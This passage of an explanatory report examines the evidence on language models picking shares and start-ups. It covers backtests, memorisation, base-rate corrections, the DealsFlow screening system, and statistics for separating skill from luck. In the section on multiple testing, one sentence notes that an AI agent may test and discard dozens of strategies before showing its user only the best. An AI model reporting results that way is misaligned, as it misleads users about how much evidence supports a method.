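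None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. A single run is a weak test, because its alpha would have had to be around 14% a year to be statistically significant. The average alpha across all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a useful average edge is very unlikely.

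Every model had a training cutoff after 2022, so in two of the three periods memory could only have helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how shares moved in 2022. When Wang asked it about particular shares without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for dates after its cutoff. But showing it the real names didn't improve its forecasts. Memory can inflate a backtest, as the Nvidia example shows, but it doesn't always do so.

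Wang also compared each decision with the same decision about a random company in the same industry on the same day. If the models had no skill, their decisions would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and they ranked at the 54th. The shares the models sold beat the market by 0.32 percentage points over the next week.

In 2022, the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. All six models lost less, having kept more than half their money in cash. The same caution hurt them in 2020, when they cut their holdings from 69% of the portfolio at the market's peak to 14% at its low, then raised them to only 42% by the end of June. A simple trend-following rule made 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, more than any model averaged in either period, although the favourable list of companies also raised the rule's returns.

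Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the disguised names, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. An investor who picks the top-ranked model after one run may therefore be choosing one that was lucky rather than skilled.

### Why good news didn't pay

The five models that traded regularly all preferred shares with good news, especially about earnings. But the news score in their instructions was almost uncorrelated with the next week's returns (rank correlation 0.004). Wang then reran two of the models without headlines, and again with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change made a measurable difference to their returns.

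Gao and colleagues found that headlines predicted returns in 2024. Wang's result may differ partly because Gao and colleagues covered more than a thousand companies, while Wang used 56 of the largest, whose prices react to news fastest. In Wang's data for 2026, much of the price move after earnings news came within the first hour, and the rest was too small to measure.

Trading costs may explain more of it, since they can cancel the profit from a model that is right about the news on average. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of headlines, its scores slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked shares changed each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain.

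The models were much better at following rules. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The rule didn't improve its choice of companies. Wang concludes that the builder of a trading agent has to supply the edge, such as private data or a tested signal, and can then rely on the model to carry out the plan.

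These results apply most directly to someone who trades large American shares every week on public news. Wang's models had one set of instructions, no web search and no long-term memory, and none was among the strongest now available. A leading model that spends an hour reading a company's accounts might choose shares better, particularly among smaller companies. But the daily picks that Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected from several models earned no significant alpha either.

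### Longer tests and live ones

Three market periods are a small sample. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER, a backtest that covers two decades and more than 100 shares. They found that the advantages earlier studies had reported for language models shrank considerably over the longer period and wider choice of companies. The models were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. Most of the two decades came before the models' training cutoffs, so their memory of that period should have inflated the results, which makes the disappointing outcome more convincing.

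In a live test, a model can't rely on memory of the results, because it has to decide before anyone knows them. DeepFund followed models in March and April 2025, and later extended the test into the second quarter. Agent Market Arena ran in August and September 2025 on two shares and two cryptocurrencies. LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days. All three tests are too short to reveal much about skill, and DeepFund and LiveTradeBench left out trading fees. Researchers also can't repeat the live tests over the same weeks with a newer model.

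Even a good result over 50 days would be evidence that a model can trade on recent news, but hardly any evidence that it can predict which companies will be more profitable in five years.

### ChatGPT's 38 shares

The basket of 38 companies that ChatGPT picked for Finder in March 2023 has in effect been a live test for years. ChatGPT chose the companies before the results existed, so neither memory of the results nor a list that left out failed companies can explain the basket's gain. In this respect, the basket is better evidence than most of the papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed.

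The basket's gain of nearly 55% is much weaker evidence of skill. The earlier rough comparison left out the last nine months of 2023. Over the whole period, the S&P 500 rose from about 4,000 to roughly 6,600, or more than 60% in dollars. The pound gained about a tenth against the dollar, so a British investor in the index would have made about 50%. Whether the basket beat the index therefore depends on which currency Finder used to measure its gain.

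To separate skill from exposure, Finder would have to run the kind of comparison that Wang ran, using the basket's daily returns. Even that would test only one list from one conversation. ChatGPT might have named quite different companies if someone had asked again the same afternoon, and nobody tracked any alternative lists. The model that chose the basket has also long since been replaced, so a good result would be only a weak reason to trust the current version.

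### Hedge funds that use AI

The best evidence on the other side comes from professional investors. Because little data exists on investors' actual use of generative AI, *Generative AI and Asset Management* infers it from funds' trades. It treats a fund as relying on the technology if its trades follow the conclusions that ChatGPT draws from companies' earnings calls. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI later earned abnormal returns (a measure similar to alpha) about two to four percentage points a year higher than those that didn't.

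That is a large difference for a professional fund, and because it comes from actual holdings, the model's memory of old prices can't have produced it, though it can inflate a backtest. But the funds chose whether to use AI, and early adopters may also have hired better analysts or bought better data at the same time. The study compares changes in each group's returns, which removes any advantage the adopters had all along, but not one they gained in the same months for another reason. The difference may also shrink as more funds use the same tools to read the same calls.

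The hedge-fund result is compatible with Wang's. A hedge fund has its own data, analysts who can spot a bad answer, and traders who can act before prices move, so a language model may help it use an advantage it already has. A private investor who asks a chatbot for ten good shares has none of these and is much closer to the position of Wang's agents.

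## Judging a model by its record on young companies

The invented fund buys stakes in start-ups, which are the hardest companies to test a model on. Few of them succeed, so even a long record contains few successes. Those that succeed usually take eight to twelve years, while a backtest on listed shares can score a model's decisions every week. Investors also tend to know what happened only to the companies they backed, so a fund's files won't show whether it was a mistake to turn a company down.

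### Nine thousand founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the careers of 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018. For each founder, a model read a summary of education, jobs and earlier ventures, limited to what was known before the company began, and predicted whether the company would succeed. Success meant a sale or stock-market listing at more than $500 million, or more than $500 million raised from investors.

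Names, places and dates were removed from the founders' records so that a model couldn't recall what a founder went on to do. This worked fairly well. An AI with web search could name 77% of a sample of successful founders from fuller versions of the records, but only 15% from the final versions.

GPT-4o did best on the researchers' combined score, and 29.1% of the founders it picked succeeded. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because Chen and colleagues had included a disproportionate number of successful founders in the test. They made up 9% of the 9,000 founders, while the researchers estimated the real share at 1.9%.

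### What a precision of 30% is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much that difference matters. The rule gives precision from the base rate, the model's hit rate (the share of future successes that it picks) and its false-alarm rate (the share of future failures that it picks).

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a model picks 16% of the successes and 3.7% of the failures. At a 9% base rate, 9,000 out of 100,000 founders will succeed. The model picks 1,440 of them and 3,367 of the 91,000 who will fail, so its precision is 1,440 out of 4,807, or 30%.

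With a base rate of 1.9%, 1,900 of the 100,000 will succeed. The same model picks 304 of them, along with 3,630 of the 98,100 failures, so its precision is 7.7%. The model is as good as before at telling the two groups apart, but its precision is lower because there are far fewer successes and more failures.

If the invented fund backed ten companies chosen with 30% precision, it could expect three successes. At 7.7% precision it could expect 0.77, with a 45% chance of no successes at all if the companies' outcomes are independent. The model would still be useful, because ten companies chosen at random would include no successes by this standard 83% of the time. The 10% base rate in the fund's earlier example uses a looser definition of success, so the fund can't combine it with these figures.

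The conversion assumes that the model picks out successful companies equally well in both groups, but it may not. VCBench counts a company as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that later raised $50 million and did reasonably well doesn't seem to fit the definition of either success or failure. A real list would include such companies, which are harder to tell from the winners.

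### Models against venture firms

The table converts the results for six of the nine models to the real base rate. The investors' figures are converted in the opposite direction, from the real base rate. Y Combinator is an American programme that backs very young start-ups.

| | Precision at a 9% base rate | Share of successes picked | Precision at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |
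| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |
| Leading venture firms | 23% | – | 5.6% |
| Y Combinator | 14% | – | 3.2% |
| Random choice | 9% | – | 1.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 looks the most impressive, but it picked only about 42 of the 9,000 founders, and none in one batch of 1,500. A fund that showed it 20 companies would nearly always get no picks. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about half of the founders, so the fund would still have most of its work to do.

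Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the models beat human investors. They scaled up the investors' results in proportion to the base rate, although they acknowledge that precision doesn't scale that way. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the table's figures for investors at a 9% base rate, which match what Bayes' rule gives. On this basis, GPT-4o still beats the leading firms, by 7.4% to 5.6%.

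Venture firms and the models chose under different conditions, though. A firm can back only founders who approach it and accept its money, while the models could choose anyone. But a firm also sees the product and the price of the stake, which the models were not shown.

Much of what the models detected may be very simple. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) used VCBench's public data to test a one-line rule that picks every founder who has previously sold a company or taken one public. The rule scored 0.289 on 900 founders, using a measure that combines precision and hit rate and gives precision more weight. GPT-4o had scored 0.251 on the full set, and a system trained specifically for the task leads the public ranking with 0.366.

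The rule can't identify most of the successful founders, because 84% of them had no earlier sale or listing. Ihlamur ran more than 120 experiments and found almost nothing in the careers of that 84% that set them apart from founders who failed.

The fund's list includes the claim that founders who have sold a company before are likely to succeed again. In VCBench, 22.8% of founders with one earlier exit succeeded. Adjusted to the real base rate, that figure is about 5.5%, so an earlier sale is worth knowing about but doesn't make success likely by the benchmark's definition.

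Published results given as multiples of a base rate need the same care. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system's picks succeeded 10.3 times as often as random ones. About 8% of the founders in the test succeeded, so over 80% of the picks did. The paper doesn't describe limiting the records to what investors could have known at the time. The system also predicted each company's total funding with an average error below 4%, which is hard to believe of a genuine forecast about a young company.

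### Fewer than one in a hundred

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) keeps the base rate low. It covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. Within 18 months, 528 of them (0.78%) had led to a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of funding from venture firms.

Three Gemini models ranked launches using 11 facts about each, such as votes, comments and team size. The researchers scored each ranking by *average precision*. To calculate it, they took the share of successes among the launches ranked up to and including each success, then averaged those shares. A random order scores roughly the base rate, here 0.008. The best of the three models scored 0.034, and a simple statistical formula scored 0.044. With only 53 successes in this part of the data, the gap could be due to chance. The models also saw no product names or descriptions,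 so the test shows little about how well they understand a business.

Ihlamur and colleagues also tried 144 statistical set-ups and combined the best of them. The combination scored 0.126 on the launches used to choose it and 0.037 on launches they had held back. An investor who tries many prompts on a few old deals and keeps the best one should expect a similar drop in performance on new deals.

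### Predictions made before the result

For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a live tournament using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that someone hopes to make. The projects had all launched after the models' training cutoffs. Everyone in the tournament worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the project's name and the money raised so far.

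Each model compared every project with each of the other 29, in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI. The researchers put every prediction in a public archive before they knew the results.

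They then compared each ranking with the order of the amounts raised, using the rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.74, which for 30 projects means it typically ranked a project about six places from its final position. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best of them was typically nine places off. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, or eleven places off, which is hardly better than a random order, at twelve.

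This is strong evidence that models have some ability to predict outcomes. The models couldn't have memorised the results, nobody could look them up, and people had the same information. Picking the best of about 20 models afterwards overstates how good that model is, but the top models also did well on a second set of 26 projects, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. The comparison with experts is less reliable because there were only three experts, none took part in the second round, and the gap between the best model and the best expert narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

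A ranking that is accurate overall isn't always profitable. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so finding the top few matters far more than ordering the rest. Csaszar and colleagues added up the money raised by each ranking's top five projects and compared it with the total for the true top five. The managers' top five raised 85% of that total, even though their ranking correlated poorly with the actual results, and the best investor's raised 50%. Several models' top fives raised more than 83%.

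The invented fund needs to predict investment returns, not how much a project will raise on Kickstarter. Kickstarter backers are buying a product, and a project that raises a lot in a month shows that its page appeals to them. It may still deliver late, lose money on every unit or find no customers afterwards. An investor's return also depends on the price of the stake, and backers don't get a stake. Six of the 30 projects raised less than $100, so part of the task was to recognise hopeless ones, which the fund has mostly done already by checking its list. A company that sells leak detectors to water utilities would also have little reason to use Kickstarter.

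### A system that can only mark down

*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes the situation closest to the fund's own. Sapphire Capital Partners, a British early-stage fund manager, uses the DealsFlow system to sort applications from start-ups. The system's developers, some of whom work for Sapphire, wanted a language model to read the applications without letting a founder's enthusiasm raise the score.

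Before the model rates a company, the system looks the company up at Companies House and runs up to ten fixed web searches about its founders, rivals, customers and market. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reads this material with the pitch deck and rates the company from 0 to 100 in six categories. For each category, it also records whether anything outside the deck supports the company's case.

Ordinary code caps the rating of any of the four factual categories that has no outside support. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unclear and 60 for a more mature company, which should have left more public evidence. The same model then reviews the ratings as a sceptic, and can propose a change only where it can name a specific contradiction or implausibility. The code ignores any proposed increase and limits each cut to 20 points.

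Suppose the leak-detector company applies. Its contract with the utility is private, so no web page confirms it. The sceptic also finds the German manufacturer with a similar device. The ratings in this example are invented, but the weights and rules are DealsFlow's.

| Category | Weight | Model's rating | Outside support | After the cap | After the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.0 | 80 | Not needed | 80 | 80 |
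| Founders | 2.0 | 85 | Not needed | 85 | 85 |
| Market | 1.5 | 82 | Yes | 82 | 82 |
| Finances and valuation | 1.5 | 70 | No | 70 | 70 |
| Customers and demand | 1.5 | 88 | No | 78 | 78 |
| Advantage over rivals | 1.5 | 84 | No | 78 | 58 |
| Weighted average | | 81.8 | | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The sceptic wanted to cut the last category to 50, but the 20-point limit kept it at 58. The cap took ten points off the customers category even though the contract is real, because the rule counts only public evidence. Without outside support in any factual category, an early-stage company can't score above 85.3, however good its founders are.

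### Companies too young to have failed

Tang and Carson tested the system on 243 investments that Sapphire made between September 2015 and April 2026. By July 2026 the investments were worth 1.53 times their cost, based mostly on Sapphire's own valuations, and 47 were complete losses. Ten companies accounted for half of the total value.

| Years since the investment | Investments | Written off | Still valued at cost | Worth more than twice the cost |
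|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 73 | 0 | 59 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 28 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 93 | 28 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 49 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

None of the 73 newest investments had failed, but that is little evidence of their quality. Their outcomes are *censored*, meaning that too little time has passed for anyone to know the result. If a test counts them as survivors, any method that happens to favour recent companies will seem better than it is.

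Tang and Carson measured the problem with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen company that survived has a higher score than a randomly chosen company that failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A formula that used only the year of each investment had an AUC of 0.72 on all 243 investments.

The researchers therefore based their main results on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, 43 of which Sapphire had written off. Among these, the year no longer helped predict outcomes (AUC 0.45). Some outcomes are not yet known, since Sapphire was holding 26 of the 142 at cost.

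VCBench has a milder form of the same fault. A founder who started in 2017 has had less time to reach $500 million than one who started in 2012, and may count as a failure for that reason alone.

### How well the scores matched the results

On the 142 older investments, the full system had an AUC of 0.71 for telling write-offs from the rest, compared with 0.68 for the same model without the cap or the sceptic. The rank correlation between score and return was 0.45 with both guardrails and 0.38 without them. These improvements are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

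Nearly all of the gain came from the sceptic. With the cap alone, the AUC stayed at 0.68. Tang and Carson didn't test averaging two ratings or using a reviewer that could also raise scores, so any kind of second review might have worked as well.

The baselines help show how hard the task was. A formula using only the sector, the stage and the size of Sapphire's first cheque reached 0.64, and the researchers don't claim that the full system beats it. Cheque size alone, a rough sign of how keen Sapphire was at the time, reached 0.51.

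The scores were more useful for identifying the best companies than for ranking the others. Investments that more than doubled averaged 77.2 points, and write-offs averaged 62.7. But the median write-off scored 65.2, about the same as the 65.0 for the median company that had lost only part of its value. The leak-detector company's 75.8 would put it close to the best group's average, but some failures also scored in that range.

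### Evidence from the future

The system searched today's web to judge decisions Sapphire had made years earlier. A company that does well attracts press coverage and customers who mention it, while the website of one that fails may disappear. Outside evidence supported 64% of the factual categories for investments that more than doubled, compared with 38% for write-offs. Tang and Carson say they can't tell whether good companies had more evidence behind them from the start or the evidence appeared after they succeeded.

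Hindsight could also have affected the ratings in other ways. Companies House shows a company's current status, so the sceptic could have raised the specific objection that a company no longer exists. GPT-6 Luna's training also ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. A score based only on the amount of outside support had an AUC of 0.61 and a rank correlation of 0.22, so support alone doesn't explain the whole result. But the model formed its ratings from the same undated pages, so the 0.71 may be too high by an unknown amount.

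Setting a date limit on the searches wouldn't have solved this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the limit, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse. Later information gets through because old pages get updated and often link to newer stories. Stricter screening helps. *OracleProto* (2026) screened each search result by the dates of the events it described, and in a sample of 10,000 results that passed, only 1.37% still leaked.

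### What strict dates leave behind

In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) tried to keep later information out of a test on start-ups. Their system gathers facts about a company, writes arguments for and against investing, criticises and rewrites them, and scores the company by comparing the remaining arguments.

The study began with 3,441 companies that five venture funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. To be included, a company needed a record of its later funding, a date for its first round, and a copy of its database entry from January 2022. The study also dropped companies that a fund had added only after the first round was public, which cut the list from 1,715 to 587. The final list had 259 companies, less than 8% of the original number.

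The funds had invested in six of the 259 companies, and two of those succeeded, which meant later raising a Series A or a larger round. Six investments are too few to support Bae and colleagues' conclusion that their system matches the precision of human investors, because one more success would have raised the funds' precision from 33% to 50%.

The system's own result is also weak. The researchers tuned it on half of the companies and tested it on the other half, where the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, was 0.24. About 25% of the companies succeeded, so ranking them at random would have done about as well. Careful date controls may have removed an advantage that hindsight gives to other systems, or this system may be poor at the task. With 130 companies in the final test, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

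### The companies that nobody backed

The DealsFlow test measures how well the system ranks 243 companies that Sapphire's analysts and investment committee had already approved. Sapphire has no recorded outcomes for the applications it rejected, so the test can't show how many good companies the system would have turned away. Obviously weak applicants are also missing, which probably made the ranking harder than sorting a normal week's applications.

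This gap matters because the test couldn't examine the only decision DealsFlow can make alone. A person has to approve every investment, but the system can reject an application automatically if its score falls below a limit that the fund sets. Tang and Carson recommend that funds sample and review the automatic rejections. They also warn that founders with little public presence could lose out without anyone reading their deck.

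Bae and colleagues partly filled the gap by following the funding of all 259 companies, including the 253 that the funds didn't back. The invented fund could easily do the same for the companies it drops from its list. But later funding shows only that other investors were convinced, and those investors may have used the same models.

### Time saved and errors left

The most immediate benefit of DealsFlow is that it saves analysts time, which doesn't depend on predicting anything. Two analysts assessed the same 20 new applications. For each one, one analyst worked by hand and the other used the system's report. The average time per application was 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 minutes with the report, not counting about six minutes in which the system ran unattended. For a list of 20 companies, that would save the invented fund more than eight hours.

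The analysts then checked all 240 claims in the reports that cited a source. The source fully supported 84% of the claims, partly supported 9%, and didn't support 4%. The sources for the rest wouldn't open. The labels that determine when the cap applies were less reliable. Six of the 48 categories that the model had marked as having outside support had none in the sources it cited, and the analysts found support for seven of the 32 it had marked as unsupported.

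Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and checking and correcting took half of the 18.9 minutes. Most of the 29 corrections toned down or removed a claim, but the analysts also found nine important issues that the reports had left out. The analysts work with Sapphire and could see the system's scores while they checked, so an outside reviewer might have been harsher. Nobody compared the quality of the finished assessments, so the slower ones may have been better.

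## How many years or investments it takes to tell skill from luck

An investor who distrusts backtests can record every recommendation a model makes from today on and wait for the results, but luck affects every result and takes years to average out.

### The wait for listed shares

Suppose a model's portfolio beats an index fund by an average of 3 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 6 points. The *information ratio* is the average gap divided by its standard deviation, here 0.5, which would be respectable for a professional fund.

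Luck has less effect on an average of several years than on a single year. Over *n* years, the standard error of the average gap, which is the typical error due to luck, is 6 ÷ √n points. The *t-statistic* compares the average gap with that error:

t = 3 ÷ (6 ÷ √n) = 0.5 × √n

The t-statistic is about the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2 or at most −2, which a method with no skill reaches about one time in 20. Reaching 2 therefore takes about (2 ÷ information ratio)² years.

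| True information ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |

The periods in the last column are longer because bad luck can also hide skill. After 16 years, a model with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of a t of at least 2. For an 80% chance, its expected t must be 2.84, which takes more years.

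Profits alone are a poor substitute for this test. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tested trading rules on 39 exchange-traded funds. A rule that held funds whose prices had been rising made 55% over nine years, compared with 23% for a portfolio with random weights, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5.

Checking prices more often hardly helps, because daily figures for one year still reflect only that year's luck. Making more independent decisions does help. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather convincing evidence within months, but an investor who buys ten companies and holds them for five years can't.

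The formula assumes that the model's skill and the size of the swings stay constant, that one year's luck is unrelated to the next's, and that the benchmark carries the same kinds of risk as the portfolio. Real markets have calm and turbulent periods and more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives how these features change the uncertainty. The waits in the table are therefore approximate, and they apply only to a method the investor chose before seeing any results.

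### Correcting for rare, large losses

Some strategies make small gains in most months and occasionally lose a great deal. Their records look excellent until a large loss arrives. Statisticians describe such returns as negatively skewed, and Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, developed a way to calculate how much longer an investor has to watch them. Their *minimum track record length* is the number of returns needed to conclude that a Sharpe ratio really is above some threshold:

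number of returns = 1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²] × [z ÷ (SR − threshold)]²

- *SR* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, such as per month.
- *Skewness* is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
- *Kurtosis* measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution.
- *z* sets the required confidence, and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95%.

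In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) calculates how many years of monthly returns are needed to conclude that a fund's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. A yearly ratio of 1 needs 2.9 years if returns are normally distributed, or 3.6 years if they are moderately skewed and have more extreme values. A ratio of 0.5 needs 11.0 and 12.3 years respectively. These periods are shorter than those in the table mainly because the one-sided test uses 1.645 where the table uses 2. An index of hedge funds specialising in technology had a ratio of 0.23 over about 11 years, and would have needed 50 years of returns to pass the test.

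López de Prado also describes a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns had been normally distributed, an investor could have been 98% confident that the true ratio was above zero. The fund had suffered a few severe losses, which reduced the confidence to 91%. A third year with the same pattern would have raised it to 95%.

A manager who passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors. Suppose 10 of 100 managers are skilled, and a test passes 80% of those and 5% of the others. On average, it passes eight skilled managers and 4.5 unskilled ones, so more than a third of those who pass are unskilled.

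### The wait for start-ups

The invented fund can only count successes, because its companies have no market price and so no yearly returns from which to calculate a t-statistic. In the earlier example based on *VCBench*, a useful selector with 7.7% precision had a 45% chance of finding no successes in ten picks, compared with 83% for a random selector with 1.9% precision.

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that the model is no better than random. A fund that started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should raise its estimate of that probability only from 50% to 65%. If one of the ten had succeeded, the fund should instead lower its estimate from 50% to 30%.

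To find out how many investments would settle the question, the fund can use the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* independent investments:

probability = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *p* is the chance that each investment succeeds, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* investments from *n*. The fund sets its threshold at the smallest number of successes that a random selector would reach no more than 5% of the time, then calculates how often the useful selector would reach it.

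| Investments | Successes required | Chance that a random selector passes | Chance that the useful selector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.5% | 18% |
| 40 | 3 | 4.0% | 60% |
| 71 | 4 | 4.6% | 81% |

The fund needs 71 investments for an 80% chance of recognising a model that picks successes four times as often as random selection would. A looser definition of success doesn't make recognising the model much easier if its advantage is smaller. The fund would need about 78 investments, at least 13 of them successful, to distinguish a precision of 20% from a base rate of 10%.

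If the fund backs ten companies a year, it will take just over seven years to make 71 investments, and the last of them may need another eight to twelve years to produce a result, so the fund would have its answer in the 2040s. Even that is optimistic, because start-ups depend on the same funding markets and tend to do well or badly together, so 71 of them provide less evidence than 71 independent trials would.

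### What venture funds' records show

Investors in venture funds have faced this problem for decades. Cambridge Associates' *Portfolio Benchmarking* (2018) examined 2,606 private funds of all kinds raised between 1995 and 2005. It ranked each fund by quartile against others of the same type and year, and measured how long funds took to settle into their final quartile. Venture funds took seven to nine years on average. Those raised in the mid-1990s, before the dot-com boom ended, took about four years, while those raised in the early 2000s took ten to twelve.

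Early on, 85% of the private funds in the study ranked in at least three of the four performance quartiles before settling. Cambridge Associates advises investors on choosing funds, so it has a commercial interest in the view that early figures aren't enough, but academic research supports the general point.

Investors can rarely wait for a fund's final ranking. According to PitchBook's *Predicting performance*, managers raise their next fund when the current one is on average only 3.5 years old. Investors then have to decide whether to commit more money based on estimated values of companies the fund has not yet sold.

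Past results still have some predictive value. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, found that when a venture fund finished in the top quarter, the same manager's next fund did so 45.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The link was weaker when they used only the results available at the time of fundraising. Among funds raised after 2000, those whose predecessor was in the top quarter at that time earned investors 1.37 times as much as the S&P 500 would have, compared with 1.05 times for those whose predecessor was in the bottom quarter.

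Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, are more pessimistic about identifying a good venture firm from its record. They separated lasting differences between firms from luck and from the market conditions that overlapping funds share, and found that the lasting differences accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in venture funds' results. A firm whose first five funds averaged in the top quarter had a 37% chance of truly belonging there. Even after 50 funds, more than any firm has run, the chance would be 53%.

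The two studies' findings can both be true. Harris and colleagues show that investing in many firms with good records would have paid off on average, while Korteweg and Sørensen show that one firm's record is weak evidence about that firm. The invented fund is judging a single model by a single record, so the second finding applies more closely to it.

### Trying many prompts and keeping the best

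An investor who can't wait may instead try several models and prompts on past data and keep whichever did best. Suppose she tries four models with five prompts each, and none of the 20 combinations has any skill. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 5% test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one of her 20 worthless methods will look proven. The chance is lower if the methods choose similar shares, and would be 5% if they all chose the same ones.

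The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of methods tested. With 20 methods, each has to pass a test that a method with no skill would pass 0.25% of the time, which raises the required t from 1.64 to 2.81. For an information ratio of 0.5, this lengthens the wait from about 11 years to 32.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction designed for investment records. It starts from the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* worthless methods would be expected to reach by luck:

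hurdle = spread × [(1 − g) × z(1 − 1/N) + g × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

*Spread* is the standard deviation of the methods' Sharpe ratios. z(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. The constants *g* and *e* are about 0.577 and 2.718.

For 20 methods, the part in square brackets is 1.90. Over five years, the yearly Sharpe ratios of worthless methods have a spread of about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, so the hurdle is 0.85. With 45 methods it is 1.0, which matches LeCompte's summary of earlier work by Bailey and colleagues. An investor who backtests 45 worthless methods over five years should therefore expect the best one to have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, which looks very good.

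The *deflated Sharpe ratio* is the confidence that the winner's true ratio is above this hurdle, after allowing for skewness and extreme returns. Investors usually ask for at least 95%. The hurdle is zero for a single method chosen in advance, so an investor who commits to one prompt before testing it needs much less evidence than one who tests many and picks the best.

Language models make very large searches easy. Gencay had GPT-4.1 propose 100 trading strategies and tested them on American shares from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. But after 102 recorded trials the hurdle was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.86. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding all the shares.

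The hurdle was much higher in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of market-prediction models. After 545 trials and with only 139 days of test data, a strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, to clear it, and none came close.

The correction works only if the investor knows how many methods were tried. An AI agent may test and discard dozens before showing its user the best one, and someone who posts a successful prompt online seldom mentions the failures. Counting also takes judgement, since two prompts that differ by one word are hardly separate trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), which describes a grading system for backtests, therefore uses an estimate of the number of independent trials.

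Deflating the Sharpe ratio also doesn't detect look-ahead bias. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed with a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated score of 1.00.

When a record is too short, a strict test will often reject a good method, as O'Connor (2024) points out in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*. The analyst then tries other methods until one passes, and that one was probably unusually lucky. A stricter test is therefore no substitute for a longer record.

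### When the model is replaced

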